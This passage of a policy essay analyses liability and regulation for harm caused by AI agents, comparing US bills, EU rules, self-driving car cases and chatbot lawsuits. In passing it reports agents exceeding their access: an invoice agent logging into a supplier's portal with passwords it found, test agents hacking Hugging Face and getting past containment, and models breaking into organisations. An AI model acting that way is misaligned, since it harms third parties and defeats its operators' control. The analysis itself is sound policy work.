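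### The Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

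The wholesaler in the invoice case runs its agent knowingly, but recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one is aware of. The wholesaler would probably be found reckless if somebody had warned it that the agent used any password it found. If nobody there had thought about passwords, the supplier would probably have a stronger claim against the developer. Any company that trains a leading model has reason to know that the model can hack, so that claim would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

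The developer's test is therefore close to negligence, while the operator's is easier to pass. Ferguson, who wants to hold whoever gives the instructions responsible, would presumably expect the reverse. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley described a more even-handed rule, under which companies would be liable for designing agents recklessly and users for deploying them recklessly. The announced wording also leaves some doubt about whether the operator or the agent has to be reckless. Hawley's article suggests it is the operator. If it is the agent, a court would have to decide what recklessness means for a program.

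Even so, the bill would close part of the gap that lets a break-in go unpunished because no human intended it. It would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to stop an operator or developer from committing hacking offences. That could help when the victims haven't noticed the break-in or can't afford a lawsuit. But the bill is about hacking, so a patient hurt by an agent's wrong entry in a hospital record would still depend on ordinary tort law.

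The forum post proposes a more drastic solution to the problem of intent. Anyone who deploys a model would be liable for its acts as if they had committed them, and where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. OpenAI would then be guilty of hacking Hugging Face. One commenter replied that an owner whose dog bites someone should pay the medical bills, but that it would be absurd to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. Another pointed out that individuals could set up a limited company to run the agent. The first objection applies only to criminal liability. The second also applies to damages, because the company might own almost nothing.

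Representative Lori Trahan took another approach in the draft CLAIM Act, which she released on 7 October. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, the draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The supplier would then no longer need to find a mistake in months of training. If the model's behaviour caused the $60,000 loss, the developer would pay regardless of its safeguards. Better safeguards would help the developer only by making such a loss less likely.

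Neither proposal had become law by 18 November, when Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed both among ideas the next Congress might take up. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That may help Trahan's proposal, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and can veto any bill Congress passes.

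### Misuse, testing and the cases in between

Dean Ball thinks a company that provides a foundational technology, one that others use for many purposes, should not be held responsible when its customers misuse it. He makes an exception for harm caused by the company's own testing. Under this rule, the 2025 espionage group would be responsible for what it did with Claude, and OpenAI would be responsible for what its test agents did to Hugging Face.

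The exception is consistent with the main argument, because a developer that tests its own model is also the operator. Ball's position is therefore close to operator liability.

But misuse and testing don't cover cases like the invoice agent's. When it entered the supplier's portal, it was doing an ordinary job for an ordinary customer, with a tendency it had picked up in training. The customer could neither see nor remove this tendency, so protecting developers from claims over such faults is much harder to justify than protecting them from claims over misuse.

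One way to handle such cases is to ask who made which decision. In 2026, Martin Hilbert, who studies communication and technology at the University of California, Davis, proposed distinguishing five layers of human choice behind an AI system. These distinctions make it harder for anyone involved to blame the machine, though a court would still have to decide how much each person's choice contributed to the harm.

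The US Senate Judiciary Committee's proposed *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, its word for operators. Under the bill, operators may be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, but can ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Victims could therefore still pursue the operator if the developer can't pay or has disappeared. The bill would also make foreign providers register, which should make them easier to sue.

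Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft bill would let a victim collect full damages from either the developer or the operator if both contributed to the harm, much as Crooked Timber suggests. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that an operator would also count as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a product. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, so a developer might no longer be able to make its customers "solely responsible" for its model's mistakes.

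Sharing liability can also weaken everyone's incentives. Suppose the law always split damages equally between the freight company and its developer. The company would then skip its approval step, just as if it expected to escape payment half the time, and the developer would ignore half the benefit of improving its model. Basing the shares on fault works better. If the developer has done its part and the company hasn't, the company owes all $20,000 of expected damages, so it adopts the step. The drawback is that the court has to judge the conduct of two companies instead of one.

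### The precedent of driving automation

Courts have already dealt with cases in which a machine does most of a job while a person is supposed to watch. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

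The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named Vasquez's inattention as the immediate cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to supervise its drivers. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

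Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, so the case against her had some basis. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention, and Uber, not Vasquez, could have kept a second person in the car, monitored its drivers or left the emergency brakes on. An employee who approves an AI agent's requests all day is in much the same position. Blaming that employee after an accident would do little to make the employer redesign the job, which is a good reason to define the operator as the organisation rather than the person at the screen.

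In August 2025, in a civil case against Tesla, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver, George McGee, and 33 percent to Tesla. McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 with the Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

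The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, leaving Tesla to pursue an appeal.

McGee's share came to about $86 million, far more than an ordinary driver could pay. If only the driver had been liable, the victims would have collected little and Tesla would have had no reason to change Autopilot. But neither party's fault excused the other. A court could treat the wholesaler and its developer in the same way, though this would be harder because a jury can picture a driver looking for a phone much more easily than an agent choosing among thousands of possible actions.

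Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to be responsible for each vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, but still has duties such as keeping it insured and taking over when it signals them to. The company must keep the car meeting the safety requirements, and the government can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. An earlier law makes the insurer compensate victims first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

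The Act also addresses several weaknesses of operator liability. The company must be of good repute and in good financial standing, and its authorisation makes it easy to find. The equivalent for the wholesaler would be an approved invoice agent that it was allowed to leave unattended, with the agent's seller responsible for its mistakes.

Such a law would be difficult to write for AI agents in general. A car has to drive safely and legally, and the British standard is the care that a competent human driver takes. An agent might both match invoices and write software, so no single test would cover its work. Britain's scheme is also largely untried, since the government plans to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

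### What changed after the chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits over chatbots are a rough test of whether liability changes what AI developers do. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. That week the company announced new safeguards for minors, such as a reminder after an hour of use. It announced a separate model for teenagers in December, days after two Texas families sued. In October 2025, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026.

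OpenAI faced a similar case in August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. On the same day, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promised parental controls, which it released about a month later. In early 2026 it began using software to estimate which users were under 18, so it could give them a more restricted version of ChatGPT.

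The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, at least on how quickly the companies acted, but that effect is hard to separate from the effects of news coverage and government pressure. Character.AI made its biggest change a year after Garcia sued, but only seven weeks after the FTC ordered several chatbot companies to hand over information, and a day after Hawley and another senator introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. In announcing the change, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI's parental controls, because the company promised them before the FTC's orders, but newspapers covered the family's story on the day of the suit.

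The suits may also have worked indirectly by drawing the attention of journalists and officials. If so, liability and regulation helped each other, and neither deserves all the credit for the change. New safeguards don't prove that harm has fallen, because teenagers can lie about their age or move to another service. The claimants were also unusually sympathetic and had tragic stories, and a supplier suing over corrupted records won't frighten a developer nearly as much.

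### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between making people pay for accidents and telling them in advance what to do.

The first consideration is *knowledge*. Liability lets the people who know most about an activity choose the precautions, while a regulator may require the wrong ones. Suppose the approval step would prevent $15,000 of expected damage at each of 1,000 freight companies. It costs $12,000 a year at 800 of them and $18,000 at the other 200, and the regulator can't tell which companies have the higher cost.

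| Approach | Who adopts the approval step | Yearly net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Companies expect to pay for all the harm | The 800 with low costs | $2.4 million |
| The regulator requires the step everywhere | All 1,000 | $1.8 million |
| Companies expect to pay for half the harm | Nobody | $0 |

The rule wastes $600,000, but it is far better than liability that companies expect to escape half the time.

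Operators nearly always know more than any regulator about their own passwords, permissions and backups, which favours liability over safety rules. The gap in knowledge is smaller for a new model's behaviour. The developer has the best information about that behaviour but may not understand it, and a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can test several companies' models, while each company sees mainly its own.

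*Ability to pay* favours regulation when the harm could exceed what the company owns, because a rule can require the precaution however little money the company has. This matters a lot for the small software company whose agent might shut down hospitals, somewhat even for the largest developers, and hardly at all when the harm is corrupted invoices.

The *chance of escaping suit* also favours regulation. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, and a victim who notices may be unable to trace the agent. An inspector can find a missing precaution before anyone is harmed, but only at companies the inspector can visit, not in the home of someone who runs an altered open-weight model.

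*Administrative cost* is generally lower under liability, because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. For AI, whether inspection is practical depends heavily on the number of companies. A government could employ enough experts to monitor a dozen developers of the most powerful models, but it couldn't inspect a million businesses that run agents.

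Together, the factors favour liability for everyday accidents at operators, and rules for the few developers whose models could cause very large losses. Shavell thought liability and rules should often apply at once, and that obeying a regulation shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability. Otherwise a company that knew of a danger the regulator had missed would have no reason to address it.

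### Audits, European powers and a voluntary accord

Illinois's audit law tries to better inform the regulator by having independent auditors check AI developers. An auditor could have asked OpenAI why agents in supposedly separate tests shared one set of credentials. Because an audit comes before the harm, it doesn't depend on a victim's ability to find who is responsible. Auditing a few developers also costs far less than auditing every operator. However, an auditor can judge only what somebody knows how to test, and one that depends on the developer for its fees may be reluctant to fail it.

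The EU's rules have more force. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and have them restricted or withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

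That is much less than the harm a catastrophe might cause, but the Commission can fine a developer before one happens. A developer may consider a fine for skipping a safety assessment much more likely than a disaster, so even a smaller sum can influence it more. However, the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it might not have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

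One American proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would avoid this gap. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in June 2026, and it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. As Crowell & Moring explain, the Commerce Secretary could also issue an emergency order restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. She evidently thinks Congress can adopt both liability and safety rules. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), about an earlier draft, describes rules that would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks or face civil penalties.

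The White House accord of 29 September depends on the companies' goodwill. Six technology companies accepted that each is responsible for developing its technology safely and endorsed "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord does well on knowledge and administrative cost, since companies choose their own controls and the government has little to do. It does nothing about a company that can't pay or expects to escape a lawsuit. Senator Andy Kim told the hearing the next day that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough and could prove to be "empty declarations".

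The accord might still indirectly make existing liability a little stronger. If a company publicly promises outside audits and then skips them, the FTC could argue that the company deceived its customers. A claimant could also cite the promised controls as evidence of what a reasonable developer does.

### The case against prior rules

The most serious objection to safety rules is that nobody knows what they should require. OpenAI's own repairs in July failed to keep its agents off the internet, and an official writing a rule a year earlier would probably not have done better. A detailed rule can also do harm if it leads companies to spend money on an outdated precaution and neglect a newer danger.

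This is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but many useful rules don't need them. Officials can require incident reports without understanding the model involved. They would learn from the reports what to require next, and victims would learn who had harmed them. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act takes a similarly flexible approach to operators. It would direct NIST to maintain standards for using agents securely, including several layers of protection in case one fails.

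Critics also fear capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft safety bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government would need a judge's agreement to block a model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused deaths or damage on this scale.

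The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Hawley objects to companies having any role in writing the rules.

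Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. Companies that seek regulation to keep out competitors usually want it to burden small firms, but the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only the largest developers. It would also require regular outside reviews and make reviewers report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Still, a company that helps write the test for blocking its own products has a reason to make that test hard to meet. Liability is also open to lobbying, since OpenAI backed the Illinois bill to limit it.

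Safety rules also take time to put in place. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, and the EU has postponed most of its duties for high-risk systems. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If a similar bill passes, officials will still need to hire experts and write detailed requirements while the models keep changing. Courts can apply negligence law today, but lawsuits can also take years. The Benavides verdict came six years after the crash.

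### The alternatives compared

The table applies the four conditions to each approach. "Shared liability" means fault-based liability in which a victim can collect the full amount from either party.

| Approach | Control | Proof | Solvency | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator liability | Encourages better permissions and supervision, but can't directly change the model | Carelessness often leaves traces in logs; intent is hard to prove after an accidental break-in | Fails for small operators and very large losses | Fails if the operator is anonymous or abroad |
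| Developer negligence | Encourages better training and safeguards, but seldom affects the decision to release | Hard, because the victim must find a mistake in the model's development | Better with a rich developer; still fails for catastrophes | Good for known companies; weak for altered or unidentified models |
| Developer strict liability | Also encourages holding back a risky model, but may make operators careless | Easier, because the victim mainly has to show that the model caused the harm | The same as developer negligence | The same as developer negligence |
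| Shared liability | Encourages care by both | Harder, because the court must judge both parties' conduct | One solvent party at fault is enough | One reachable party at fault is enough |
| Prior rules | Work if the regulator knows which precautions to require | Don't require proof of harm, but do require inspections or honest reports | Can prevent losses nobody could pay for, but don't compensate victims | Good for large developers; poor for criminals and downloaded models |
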